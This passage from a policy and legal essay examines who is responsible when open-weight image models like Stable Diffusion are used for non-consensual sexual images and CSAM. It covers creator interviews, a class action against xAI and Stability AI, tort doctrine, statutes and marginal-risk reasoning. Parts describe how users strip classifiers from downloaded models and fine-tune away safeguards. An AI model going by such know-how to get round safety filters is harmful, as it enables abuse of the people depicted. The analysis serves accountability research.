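Pressure from other companies had a clearer effect. One leader said the project published its ethical statements after Google removed it from search results and GitHub put its page behind a login. He also adopted a code of conduct, which GitHub required before removing the login.

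Widder and colleagues separate harm caused by faults in the software from harm caused by its use. Open code helps with faults, since outsiders can find them and trace who introduced them. But it doesn't show what users are doing, and it gives people who want to misuse the software a working tool.

The two later studies of people who publish models, by Kang and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, largely agree about the lack of control. Some participants in both held users responsible for misuse, and one of Tang and colleagues' interviewees wanted a licence that freed the creator from all responsibility. By contrast, the developer in Mink and colleagues' study who blocked photo uploads accepted some responsibility for preventing misuse. The image-model creators interviewed by Kang and colleagues were much less attached to Freedom 0 than the members of the face-swap project. They wanted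 to trace users, block some of them and enforce their own terms, perhaps because hosting platforms give them a reputation and sometimes an income to protect. The groups interviewed differ too much to show whether attitudes have changed since 2022.

### Does a card or licence change what users do?

To find out whether a warning reduces misuse, researchers would need to compare how similar users behave with and without seeing it. No published study appears to have done this for a model card, a warning or a licence. This is a serious gap in the case for disclosure, which can prevent misuse only if it changes somebody's behaviour.

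The closest experiment measured downloads. For *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for similar models whose cards they hadn't changed. With each model's downloads measured relative to its earlier level, the estimated effect is:

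effect = average change for the 42 models − average change for the comparison models

Subtracting the second change removes trends that affected both groups. But a better model card could attract more users simply by making the model easier to understand, and a change in downloads wouldn't show how many users misused it.

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, analysed the licences of 1.7 million models on Hugging Face and found that more developers were adopting licences with use restrictions. As their title suggests, it is much harder to tell whether users comply.

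A model card might influence the person who writes it more than the people who read it. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) argues that documenting child safety measures gives developers a natural moment to check them, and cites research in which filling out cards prompted ethical reflection. But developers can still release a model without safeguards, and a card that discloses this may help offenders find the model, so disclosure could make some misuse easier.

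Rules can also provoke people. Some participants in the study by Mink and colleagues first became interested in making sexual content when a company's filter blocked or annoyed them, and one enjoyed helping others break AI companies' terms of service. But a community moderator tightened the group's rules against non-consensual content after being interviewed. These examples don't show how a typical user would respond to a warning.

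A hosting platform could run a better test by showing a notice about consent to a random half of the people downloading a model, then comparing how often the two groups upload material that breaks the platform's rules. This would miss private use, but it would measure misuse rather than popularity.

### Who doesn't give interviews

All the interviewees in these studies were volunteers, and the researchers relied mainly on what interviewees said about themselves. In pilot interviews, Kang and colleagues noticed signs that people were answering in ways that made them look responsible, so the researchers started raising common public concerns first. This may have made it easier for interviewees to admit to problems, but it couldn't remove the incentive to look good.

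The samples are also small. Even if Kang and colleagues had chosen their 19 participants at random, they would have had about a 14% chance of missing a view held by one creator in ten (0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.14). Recruitment probably mattered more than sample size. Widder and colleagues chose their project because its leaders were unusually willing to discuss ethics. They didn't interview members of a rival project that, according to those leaders, linked directly to a pornographic website.

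Mink and colleagues recruited most of their participants from a community that banned the sharing of NCII, so three out of 28 is not a reliable estimate of how common NCII is. They also warned participants that they would report anyone who gave a detailed account of making child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Nobody admitted to making any, but anyone who had would have had a strong reason not to say so.

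A few studies have sought out abusers directly. Monash Lens' *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* describes research led by the criminologist Asher Flynn that included interviews with both perpetrators and victims. Mink and colleagues note that it covered ten perpetrators and likewise found that their motives included curiosity and bonding with peers. Ten people willing to discuss their abuse may differ considerably from those who never would, such as the 4chan producers who sell fake sexual images through private messages.

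Researchers can also study what people write online without interviewing them. *Perspectives on Non-consensual Deepfake Pornography* (Le and Döring, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions started by perpetrators, victims and bystanders. Many replies offered support or moral reflection, but others played down the harm or showed fascination with the technology. This method reaches some people who would refuse an interview, though they still choose what to reveal. It can't reach people who make images and never tell anyone.

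## Lawsuits and laws on the developer's liability

Many of the model creators in those interviews thought that responsibility passes to the user once a model is released. Five women and girls are challenging that view in a federal court in California by suing two makers of original models, Stability AI and xAI (which makes Grok). The suit concerns sexual images that other people made from the plaintiffs' childhood photographs. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the claims against Stability AI can proceed, so its part in the abuse remains an allegation.

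### The class action against xAI and Stability AI

Three teenagers from Tennessee brought the case in the Northern District of California on 16 March 2026, at first against xAI alone. In their *Class Action Complaint* (Baehr-Jones, Martin and colleagues, 2026), they allege that a friend of one plaintiff used an app on his phone to turn ordinary photographs of them, including a yearbook portrait, into nude images. He allegedly posted images of at least 18 other girls too, and traded some of the files with strangers. Police arrested him in December 2025.

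According to the March complaint, police told one plaintiff's mother that the app used xAI's technology. The plaintiffs argued that xAI had licensed access to Grok without releasing the model itself, so any image made through such an app must have come from xAI's servers.

The plaintiffs amended the complaint on 14 July. Two new plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, allege that adults used Grok on their childhood photographs. The three Tennessee plaintiffs added Stability AI as a defendant to their claims. According to the NPR report carried by Michigan Public, they now state in the complaint that the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools".

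The case against Stability AI depends on that sentence. Public accounts of the amendment don't explain how the plaintiffs learned this, or whether they still say the same app used Grok. Both statements could be true, because an app can send different requests to different models. But the plaintiffs will eventually need to show which model made the images of them.

The plaintiffs will also need to show how the app got access to the model. If it used Stability AI's hosted service, the company could have checked the prompts and pictures, and the case would closely resemble the one against xAI. The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, however, says the claims concern open-weight models that other companies used to build "nudify" apps. If so, the best evidence is probably in the app maker's records, since Stability AI has none.

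The model version an app is built on also matters. Stability AI shared the work on Stable Diffusion 1 with others, and Runway published version 1.5, so it would be easier to dispute who the responsible developer was for an app built on version 1.5 than for one built on SDXL.

### What the plaintiffs claim

The March complaint contained 13 counts against xAI. Michigan Public lists the claims in the amended complaint as producing CSAM, benefiting from sex trafficking, negligence, defective design and public nuisance, but does not specify which claims apply to which of the two defendants. The table lists the original counts, and the last column gives the likely difficulty in applying each one to a developer that only released weights.

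| Claim | Allegation against xAI in March | Likely difficulty with released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Producing, distributing and possessing CSAM (three counts) | Grok made the images on xAI's servers, which stored them and sent them to the user | The developer never held or sent the images |
| Benefiting from sex trafficking | xAI profited from customers who made and traded the images | The developer may have earned nothing from the user or the app |
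| Using a person's likeness for profit | xAI used the girls' likenesses to sell subscriptions | The developer didn't choose or use the likenesses |
| Unfair competition | xAI broke the law and left out standard safeguards | Part of the claim depends on proving other violations |
| Defective design (strict liability and negligence, two counts) | Safer designs were available | Other people may have altered the model |
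| Negligent undertaking | xAI failed to take care to prevent such images | The plaintiffs must show that the developer took on this task |
| Breach of a safety statute | xAI didn't report suspected CSAM to NCMEC | The developer may have had nothing to report |
| Emotional distress (negligent and intentional, two counts) | xAI ignored a known risk to children | The developer is several steps away from the injury |
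| Public nuisance | xAI's conduct harmed the public as well as the plaintiffs | Other companies released similar models |

The first three counts rest on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets people who were harmed as minors by certain child sexual abuse offences sue for actual damages or a fixed $150,000. The offences require knowledge, which is hard to prove against a company that never saw the file or the person who made it, even if it knew in general that some users would make such images.

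The trafficking claim may be even harder to win. The March complaint treats producing and trading CSAM as a "commercial sex act". A defendant will probably reply that the perpetrator altered a photograph and nobody performed a sex act, though the girl in the photograph is still harmed. The negligence and design claims fit Stability AI's situation better because they concern what the company did before release.

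The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI trained early models on data containing CSAM, then introduced stronger protections in version 2 and dropped them when users complained. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* quotes the complaint's claim that models capable of sexually explicit images "would foreseeably be used to generate CSAM" without safeguards in the model itself.

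Some of these allegations are better supported than others. Researchers have established that the original data contained some CSAM, but they reported it in December 2023, sixteen months after the first release. According to CyberScoop, the plaintiffs claim that Stability AI already knew about it when it released the model. The model card shows only that the developers knew about adult material. An internal email or a warning from a colleague could settle whether they also knew about the CSAM, and the plaintiffs can demand such documents if the case reaches discovery.

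The filter for version 2 is well documented, but the public evidence that the company later removed it is indirect. The company's training records should show what it filtered out of the data for each version.

Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety wasn't a top priority was "categorically wrong", and that it had "implemented robust safeguards". In the published parts of its statement, the company didn't say whether it had loosened its filter after version 2 or which model the app used.

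### The proposed classes and the state of the case

The plaintiffs want to represent two nationwide groups, one for each company, and matching groups for Tennessee. According to Lieff Cabraser, the group suing Stability AI would include everyone in the United States whose real images as a minor were used to make sexually explicit content through apps built on the company's models.

A judge must approve such a group before the case can proceed as a class action, and the members of this one could be hard to identify. xAI has accounts and server records, but Stability AI can't list the apps built on its weights, let alone the people whose photographs the apps' customers uploaded. Many victims don't know that an image exists, and those who do may not know which model produced it.

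The allegations about the two new plaintiffs show what a company that hosts its model can be asked to do. One plaintiff's stepfather allegedly used Grok to make about 7,000 images from a single photograph. xAI sent NCMEC one report, which, according to Lieff Cabraser, included the original photograph but none of the generated images and no internet address for the user. The plaintiffs say xAI then ignored investigators' requests for weeks. If this is true, xAI had information that could have identified an abuser and failed to pass it on. Stability AI would never have had that information about someone using a downloaded copy of its model.

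Other people have sued xAI separately, including four plaintiffs who say that Grok made sexualised images of them without their consent. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reported that xAI asked the judge to pause their case and move it to Texas, because X's terms require users to sue there. Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported that the judge refused both requests in what appears to be the same case. The ruling doesn't decide whether xAI is liable, and Stability AI isn't a party to the case.

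A similar argument would be even weaker for Stability AI. Three of the four plaintiffs in the xAI case had X accounts, so xAI could at least say that they had accepted its terms. The Tennessee plaintiffs may never have downloaded Stable Diffusion, and a licence can't take away the rights of somebody who never agreed to it.

### Duty and defect when someone else commits the crime

In a negligence case, the plaintiffs must show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused their injury. Under strict product liability, they must show that the product was defective instead of showing that the company was careless. Different states' rules may apply to different plaintiffs, but California's illustrate the main difficulties.

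American law expects people to take reasonable care not to create a danger themselves, but it doesn't generally require them to protect strangers from crime. California's Supreme Court relied on this distinction in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), a case about athletes whose coach had sexually abused them. It held that a defendant who didn't create the danger owes a duty to protect the victim only in special circumstances, such as a close enough relationship with the victim or the abuser.

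Stability AI has no such relationship with a schoolgirl in Tennessee or with the boy or man who altered her picture, so the plaintiffs need to argue that the release itself created the danger. The company can answer that it published a general tool, and that the app maker and the perpetrator put it to this use. Courts deciding whether to recognise a duty also consider how predictable the harm was, how closely the defendant's conduct is connected to it, and what burden the duty would impose. The research and lawful art that depend on open weights are therefore relevant to the decision.

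A product liability claim also requires a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms sued the publisher of the guidebook they had relied on. A federal appeals court ruled that the information in the book wasn't a product under product liability law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to go forward over the design of its app. Model weights fall somewhere between the information in a book and an app. People can run the file like a program, but many get it for free, so there may be no sale.

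If the weights are a product, California courts can apply two tests for defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, including whether a safer alternative was feasible. Version 2 is an obvious candidate for the safer alternative, since Stability AI itself made it. The two sides would probably argue over whether the filter necessarily made its pictures of people weaker.

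A rule of evidence normally stops plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective. The rule would probably not exclude evidence of version 2, because Stability AI released it in 2022, before the alleged abuse in 2025.

The March complaint alleges that Grok didn't change substantially between its release and its use, and that the users who made the images used it as intended. Both claims will be much harder to make about Stable Diffusion, because someone built an app around it and may have fine-tuned it first, and the perpetrator broke the licence. Under the component parts doctrine, a company that supplies a sound part is usually not liable when someone else builds a dangerous product from it, so the plaintiffs will have to show that Stable Diffusion itself was defective. Stability AI's advertising helps them because it promoted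 fine-tuning, which the company therefore can't easily call an unforeseeable alteration.

The plaintiffs also need a different standard of care from the one in March. Their first complaint lists eleven "industry-standard" measures for image generators, including prompt filters, output filters, matching against known abuse images, and reports to NCMEC. Most of them work only on a server, so a developer that releases weights can do little beyond filtering the training data, testing the model and training it to avoid harmful output. A court would have to decide whether doing these few things well is enough, or whether a developer that can't do the rest should not have released the model.

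### Causation and foreseeability

A hosting platform, several parties that modified the model, an app maker and the perpetrator may stand between the developer and the person in the picture. To hold the developer liable, the plaintiffs must show that its failure was a real cause of the injury, and that the injury wasn't too remote for the developer to answer for.

The first part depends on what the app maker would have done if Stability AI had released only models with effective filtering. It might have given up, retrained one of those models on explicit images, or chosen a competitor's model. The laboratory results on fine-tuning favour the company, while the lack of interest in building on version 2 favours the plaintiffs.

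A civil court generally asks whether something was more likely than not. If a safeguard would have stopped 30% of nudification apps (a hypothetical figure), it would have spared many people, but no individual plaintiff could prove from that figure alone that it would probably have spared her. Evidence that safeguards reduce abuse overall therefore supports regulation better than it supports an individual claim for damages.

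The second part concerns the perpetrator's choice. A third person's crime can break the legal connection between a company's carelessness and an injury, but it usually doesn't when the company's conduct was careless because it risked that kind of crime. For example, a landlord who leaves an apartment building's front door broken for months can't escape a claim just because a burglar walked through it.

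A court must then decide how precisely the developer had to foresee the crime. In deciding whether a duty exists, California courts consider whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the particular event. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered prizes to whoever first found a disc jockey as he drove around the city. Two teenagers racing to reach the disc jockey forced another driver off the road, killing him. The station couldn't have predicted which listeners would do this or whom they would harm, but California's Supreme Court upheld its liability because reckless driving was a predictable result of the contest.

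This rule favours the plaintiffs, who needn't show that the developers of Stable Diffusion could have predicted a particular user, tool or app. They must still show that the developers could have foreseen the relevant kind of harm, which the two sides will describe differently. The model card from August 2022 mentions impersonation and unwanted sexual content. A defendant could argue that these are very different from a classmate making CSAM with a phone app. By the time SDXL came out in July 2023, people had been making sexual fakes with Stable Diffusion for nearly a year. The later the version used in the app, the harder it will be to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

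Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers "foreseeably contribute" to harm when they train realistic video models without effective filtering, add too few safeguards and release the weights. The plaintiffs might cite this as expert opinion, but it isn't a legal test. The conclusion also relies on events after 2022, whereas a court must judge each release by what the company could have known at the time.

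### How a published warning can help or hurt

A developer can cite its model card and licence as evidence that it took care, since they informed app makers and everyone else in the supply chain of what the model could do and prohibited the abuse. Product law sometimes lets a supplier rely on an informed intermediary to take precautions. The Stable Diffusion model card said the model wasn't fit for use in products without additional safety mechanisms, so an app maker who added none would struggle to argue that the developer failed to warn it.

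Plaintiffs can also use the same sentence to show that the developers knew the model needed further protection and released it to people who might not add any. Each forecast of misuse makes it harder for a developer to argue later that the misuse was unforeseeable. Lawyers therefore have a reason to advise vague documentation, but a company that says nothing may face a claim that it failed to warn.

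A warning protects people who can act on it. A carpenter who reads that a saw has no guard can keep his hands away from the blade, but the girl in the photograph never saw the model card and couldn't have done anything about the risk if she had. California has long allowed injured bystanders to bring product claims, and the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that warnings are not a substitute for a reasonably safe design. A warning is therefore a much better defence against a customer's claim than against hers.

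A developer's public commitments can also add to its legal risk. The March complaint bases its "industry standards" partly on recommendations from Thorn, All Tech Is Human and the Tech Coalition. Stability AI has signed Thorn and All Tech Is Human's child safety commitments and joined the Tech Coalition, so it would struggle to dismiss these recommendations as irrelevant. If it promised to take a precaution and didn't, the plaintiffs could use the promise to show that the precaution was feasible. They would still have to prove that leaving it out caused the harm.

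### Does platform immunity apply?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what other people post. Miller (2026) pointed out in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* that the March case could test the limits of this immunity. The immunity doesn't cover content the company helped to create, which is presumably why the plaintiffs insist in their complaint that a generated picture is "the model's own creation" and that the user controls nothing after the prompt.

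Stability AI, unlike xAI or a social network, didn't host the images. The plaintiffs object to how it trained and released its own model, and aren't asking it to delete someone's post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed parents whose sons died in a high-speed crash to sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because the claim was about the product's design. That reasoning seems to fit the claims against Stability AI reasonably well, although the company could argue that the harmful content still came from someone else.

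Hosting platforms have a stronger claim to immunity than developers, since other people upload most of the models on their sites. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed a case over fraudulent apps in Google's store on this ground, though the plaintiffs may amend their complaint. They had argued that Google advertised the store as safe. A court might dismiss a victim's suit against Hugging Face or Civitai over an uploaded adapter for the same reason.

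Courts don't apply the immunity uniformly. According to Courthouse News, a judge in Oakland dismissed only part of a large case alleging that Meta, TikTok and others designed apps that harm children. *A Roundup of Recent Section 230 Decisions Involving Sex Abuse or CSAM*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes an Alabama case in which the judge refused to dismiss the claims against Pornhub's owner and let the case proceed as a class action. Congress also exempted some trafficking claims from the immunity in 2018, which may explain why the plaintiffs included one despite its difficulties.

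### Disclosure or prevention in the statutes

In a lawsuit, a court decides after the event whether a developer did enough. A statute can define in advance what is enough, but the laws in this area apply to different people and impose different duties.

| Law | Main target | Is disclosure enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Arkansas Act 827 | Includes developers | No, the test is "reasonable safeguards" |
| Minnesota's nudification law | Nudification apps | No, the app must not offer the function |
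| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Developers and some modifiers | Largely, except for the most powerful models |
| EU ban on nudification systems | Companies that supply the systems, and users | No |
| UK offence on CSAM image generators | People who make, adapt, possess or supply them | No |
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish intimate images, and platforms | It places no duty on a developer as such |

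The Arkansas test comes closest to the question in the California case. A developer can't meet a requirement for safeguards with a warning, because a warning doesn't change the model. But what counts as "reasonable" is open to dispute when users can remove the safeguard. A safety classifier that blocks nearly every explicit image is a substantial safeguard when the model runs on the developer's server, but a trivial one when users can download the model and remove the classifier. If a court considered only the model as released, the original Stable Diffusion might do fairly well. If it considered what would happen after third parties downloaded the model, it would need the kind of fine-tuning tests that few developers publish.

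Lieff Cabraser (2026) describes Minnesota's new law as a ban on "nudify" apps that let users create explicit deepfakes. An earlier 2025 bill would have prohibited anyone who owned or controlled a website, app or other software from letting people use it for this purpose, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. An app maker can comply by removing the function, but the developer of a general image model has no dedicated "undress" function to remove and no longer controls the copies after release. Whether such wording covers the developer therefore depends on how a court interprets "control" and whether publishing a capable model counts as allowing the use.

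The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the two documentation duties but must still have the copyright policy and publish the training summary.

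Some downloadable models don't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence doesn't count as free and open-source for the exemption if, for example, it requires some commercial users to buy a separate licence. Stability AI's community licence requires this of businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue, so the company's recent image models probably don't qualify.

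The EU AI Act requires prevention mainly from developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, even if the weights are open. Image models have usually needed far less computing power, so their developers can often satisfy this part of the Act with documentation, without testing whether the model can produce sexual images of real people.

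People who modify a model can take on the developer's duties too, but usually only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If they don't know that figure, the guidelines let them use a third of 10²³ calculations instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²². A home graphics card that manages 10¹⁴ calculations a second does 9 × 10¹⁶ in 15 minutes, the time it can take to train an adapter of a particular person:

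(3.3 × 10²²) ÷ (9 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 370,000

The adapter therefore falls below the threshold by a factor of several hundred thousand. The threshold sensibly spares hobbyists from industrial regulation, but the amount of computing is a poor guide to how harmful an adapter is. The person who trained this one on a classmate's photographs has no duties under these rules.

The EU has tried to close part of this gap with a direct ban. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to add nudification and CSAM generation to the Act's list of prohibited practices, and the ban was due to apply from 2 December 2026. It appears to cover systems made for this purpose and systems supplied without reasonable measures to prevent it. The second category matters most for general models. A warning wouldn't count as a reasonable measure, and companies will have to find out what does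 when users can alter the system. The ban also concerns AI "systems", which usually means working applications, so it may apply more easily to app makers than to developers that publish only the weights.

A separate EU directive on product liability treats software as a product. Member states must apply it to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which would be too late for Stable Diffusion 1. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. This would protect a volunteer, but perhaps not a company that releases model weights for free to attract paying customers. According to the directive's preamble, a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer. A victim would still have to prove that the product was defective and that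 the defect caused the harm.

Britain has gone furthest in criminalising the tools themselves. Its Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply an image generator designed for CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers tools "made or adapted" for this use. An adapter trained on abuse images meets it, even if nobody uses the adapter to make a picture. Stable Diffusion as released does not, because its developers made it for general use. The offence therefore applies to people who modify the model for CSAM, but not to its original developers.

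The British legislation also lets the government authorise AI companies and child protection groups to test models for their ability to produce CSAM. These tests could show whether the stand-ins that American developers have to use, such as adult nudity, reliably indicate that ability, and whether a safeguard still works after fine-tuning. But the legislation does not require such testing, so a developer can still release a model without it.

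The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, addresses the publication of images rather than the development of models. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including computer-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

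A victim who finds her picture on a social network can use that law without knowing which model produced it, how the perpetrator altered it, or who released the weights. She therefore avoids the problems of proof that the Tennessee plaintiffs face. But she has to find the picture first, and by then other people may have seen and copied it. The Act gives her no claim against the developer, and it doesn't cover someone who makes an image and keeps it private.

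## Arguments about who is responsible for a release

Laws and court rulings determine who must pay damages or stop doing something, but not who deserves blame, and people who build AI disagree about that. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that about half of natural language processing researchers thought professionals should be responsible when people misuse a publicly released system.

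Both sides generally accept that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them. But people draw three different conclusions from this:

- The developer can't control what people do with the model, so the user alone is responsible.
- The developer can't undo the release, so it owes more care beforehand.
- The developer has disclosed the risks, so responsibility passes to informed users.

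### Blaming only the user

According to MacDirectory, Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI when it released Stable Diffusion, said that using the model ethically and within the law was up to the people who ran it. Ben Brooks, the company's head of public policy, argued more carefully in a late 2023 *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* that models are components in a tool and that users ultimately decide how to share and present what they make. He compared AI with other technologies that people can use for good or ill, from screwdrivers to satellite navigation.

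Someone who makes a sexual image of a classmate deserves most of the blame, but blaming the user fully doesn't clear everyone else, because blame isn't a fixed quantity. If a pharmacy leaves its morphine unlocked and somebody steals it, the thief is guilty of theft and the pharmacy is still negligent, because it could have locked the cupboard even though it couldn't control the thief. Similarly, a developer controls the training data, the tests and the release date before a release, and loses control afterwards because it chose to publish.

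Adobe has little control over what people do with Photoshop, and few people blame it for fake nudes made with the program. Losing control over how a product is used therefore can't be enough to make a company responsible for its misuse.

But a Photoshop user has to find a picture of a suitable body and know how to blend it with a face. Stable Diffusion 1 could generate the body, because it had learned from pornography, and it required much less skill. Adobe couldn't stop people from combining two photographs without ruining its program, whereas Stability AI could filter pornography out of its training data, and did so for version 2 three months later. How much blame a developer deserves seems to depend on what its product adds to the abuse and how easily the developer could have reduced that contribution.

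Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued in 2022 that OpenAI and Stability AI shared responsibility for harm from image generators because their efforts to prevent misuse had "foreseeably failed". The case against OpenAI is weaker because it kept its own model on its servers. If showing that something is possible made a company responsible for every imitation, most scientists would also be responsible for what others made by imitating their work.

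Kamachee, Casper, Yew and colleagues later limited the charge to developers who release realistic video models without adequate filtering and safeguards. They describe the harm as "mitigatable", so the charge covers only abuse that reasonable precautions would have reduced. The developer needs to have foreseen the kind of abuse, but not who would commit it.

By late 2023 Stability AI no longer placed all the responsibility on users. Brooks described four "lines of defense" against misuse: developers make the model safer before release, companies that host it filter prompts and images, laws punish users who misuse it, and other AI systems detect the results. By calling its own work the first line of defense, the company accepted some responsibility for doing it well.

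### Marginal risk, step by step

To judge what a release adds, someone has to compare it with what people could already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk:

marginal risk = misuse with the release − misuse that would have happened anyway

The 25 authors came from universities, policy groups and companies, including Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open-weight models. They set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, adapted from computer security. They also worked through the steps for NCII. With some detail from Kamachee and colleagues about the tools available before August 2022, the assessment for Stable Diffusion goes roughly like this:

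1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Individuals, or groups on sites such as Reddit and Telegram, make sexual pictures of celebrities or people they know. Most have little money or technical training.
2. Describe the risk that already exists. People had long used Photoshop for this, and face-swapping and "nudification" tools had been spreading since about 2017. By 2020 a single Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
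3. Describe the existing defences. Social media companies could remove the images, and a non-profit called StopNCII coordinated removals across several sites. But the older software ran on home computers and had already spread widely.
4. Look for evidence of what the new model adds. Users could fine-tune Stable Diffusion to depict a particular person in any scene they described. Once someone shared the result, people without skills could use it. Photoshop took time and practice, and most earlier AI tools were less flexible or less realistic.
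5. Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally not feasible to stop the spread of models that run on a laptop or phone. They did think platforms could and should remove derivative models made for NCII.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. Better safeguards in future models won't affect copies already in use, and abusers may move to anonymous or encrypted services.

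Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" for NCII. This is probably right, but they rely on what the models can do and several real incidents, and don't compare how much abuse occurred before and after the models were released. The Telegram bot also shows that some people without technical skill could make such images two years before Stable Diffusion.

Kamachee and colleagues cite figures on what happened next. The research company Graphika counted more than 24 million visitors to the websites of 34 providers of synthetic NCII in September 2023. Another company, ActiveFence, found that discussions about making NCII of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. These figures are consistent with a large effect, but nobody can reliably quantify Stable Diffusion's marginal risk. The figures cover website visits and discussions rather than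 images, and they don't separate Stable Diffusion from other tools.

The same method can give a very different answer for another kind of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found low marginal risk from open models that search software for security flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. Their finding concerned the models of early 2024 and is weak evidence about today's much more capable ones.

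They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly covered some of the steps. The exception, a 2023 study of CSAM by Thiel and colleagues, found that less than 1% of the material on dedicated forums was photorealistic and computer-generated, but that most of the computer-generated material came from Stable Diffusion models.

The result also depends on the baseline. Stable Diffusion added a lot of risk compared with a well-guarded hosted service, but it might have added much less compared with one as poorly guarded as Grok was in early January 2026. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosted models are safe. More than two years later, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls it unclear how much extra risk open-weight models pose compared with closed ones.

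A comparison on release day can also miss what happens later. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections, and recommends setting triggers for new evaluations. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of a release. They also acknowledge that it covers only known risks, so an assessor who followed all six steps in August 2022 could still have missed DreamBooth.

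### When other models are already available

Developers sometimes argue that holding back a model is pointless because people will use another one. Mostaque took a similar view in 2022. According to a commentary in the Taipei Times (2022), he told critics that fake images were inevitably becoming more common and people would have to get used to them.

The argument that a release adds little to what is already available was a weak defence of the first Stable Diffusion, because people couldn't yet download anything comparable. At most, Stability AI could argue that someone else would soon have released a similar model. If that would have taken six months, releasing Stable Diffusion let the abuse begin six months earlier. The model also gave people a shared base for their tools and adapters, many of which remained in use long afterwards.

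The marginal-risk argument is stronger now that people can choose among many capable open-weight models. If ten developers release equally good models and people use them to make 10,000 abusive images a month, each developer can correctly say that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, since users would switch to the other nine. Each release then has a marginal risk of about zero, although together the ten developers made all 10,000 images possible. Marginal risk is useful for predicting what one more release will change, but it's a poor way to assign blame for harm that several developers enabled.

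Kamachee and colleagues call the claim that restraint is useless the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply that obstacles still reduce abuse, especially this kind, because many perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. As a parallel, they cite research on online piracy, including a finding that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%.

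Other research on piracy complicates the parallel. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2019) studied what happened when British courts ordered internet providers to block piracy sites. When the providers blocked one dominant site, The Pirate Bay, in 2012, its users went to other piracy sites or to services that could get around the block, and their use of legal sites didn't rise.

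In 2014 the providers blocked 53 sites at once. This time people pirated less, and their use of legal subscription sites rose by 7–12% (Danaher and Hersh, 2020). The researchers think the larger block worked because finding and learning to use another site had become more trouble. They followed people for only three months after each round of blocking, so they couldn't tell how long the effect lasted (Advanced Television, *Study*, 2020).

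These results support friction in general, but they also support part of the objection. A single developer that holds back a model when equally good ones are available is in much the same position as the court that blocked only The Pirate Bay. When Stability AI filtered version 2, many people kept using version 1. The piracy research therefore supports joint action by several developers and hosting platforms more than it supports restraint by one company.

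The comparison breaks down in other ways too:

- Someone who can't find a pirated film can pay to watch the same film. Someone who wants a fake nude of a particular woman has no lawful substitute, although a person who is merely curious might settle for ordinary pornography.
- People return to piracy sites whenever they want something new. A person who has downloaded an image model can use it for years, so later obstacles mostly affect newcomers.
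- New piracy sites are cheap to set up, but few organisations can train a leading image model. One developer's restraint could therefore matter more than one blocked site, especially if its model would be the first of its kind.

The last difference matters most for a developer whose model is much better than any already available. Citing an August 2023 estimate, Brooks told senators that Stable Diffusion models underpinned up to 80% of all AI-generated images. If that was even roughly right, Stability AI could hardly claim that its decisions had no effect.

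### More care before an irreversible release

A developer that can't correct a mistake later has a good reason to look harder for it beforehand. Delaying a release for more testing is worthwhile if:

*p* × *H* > *B*

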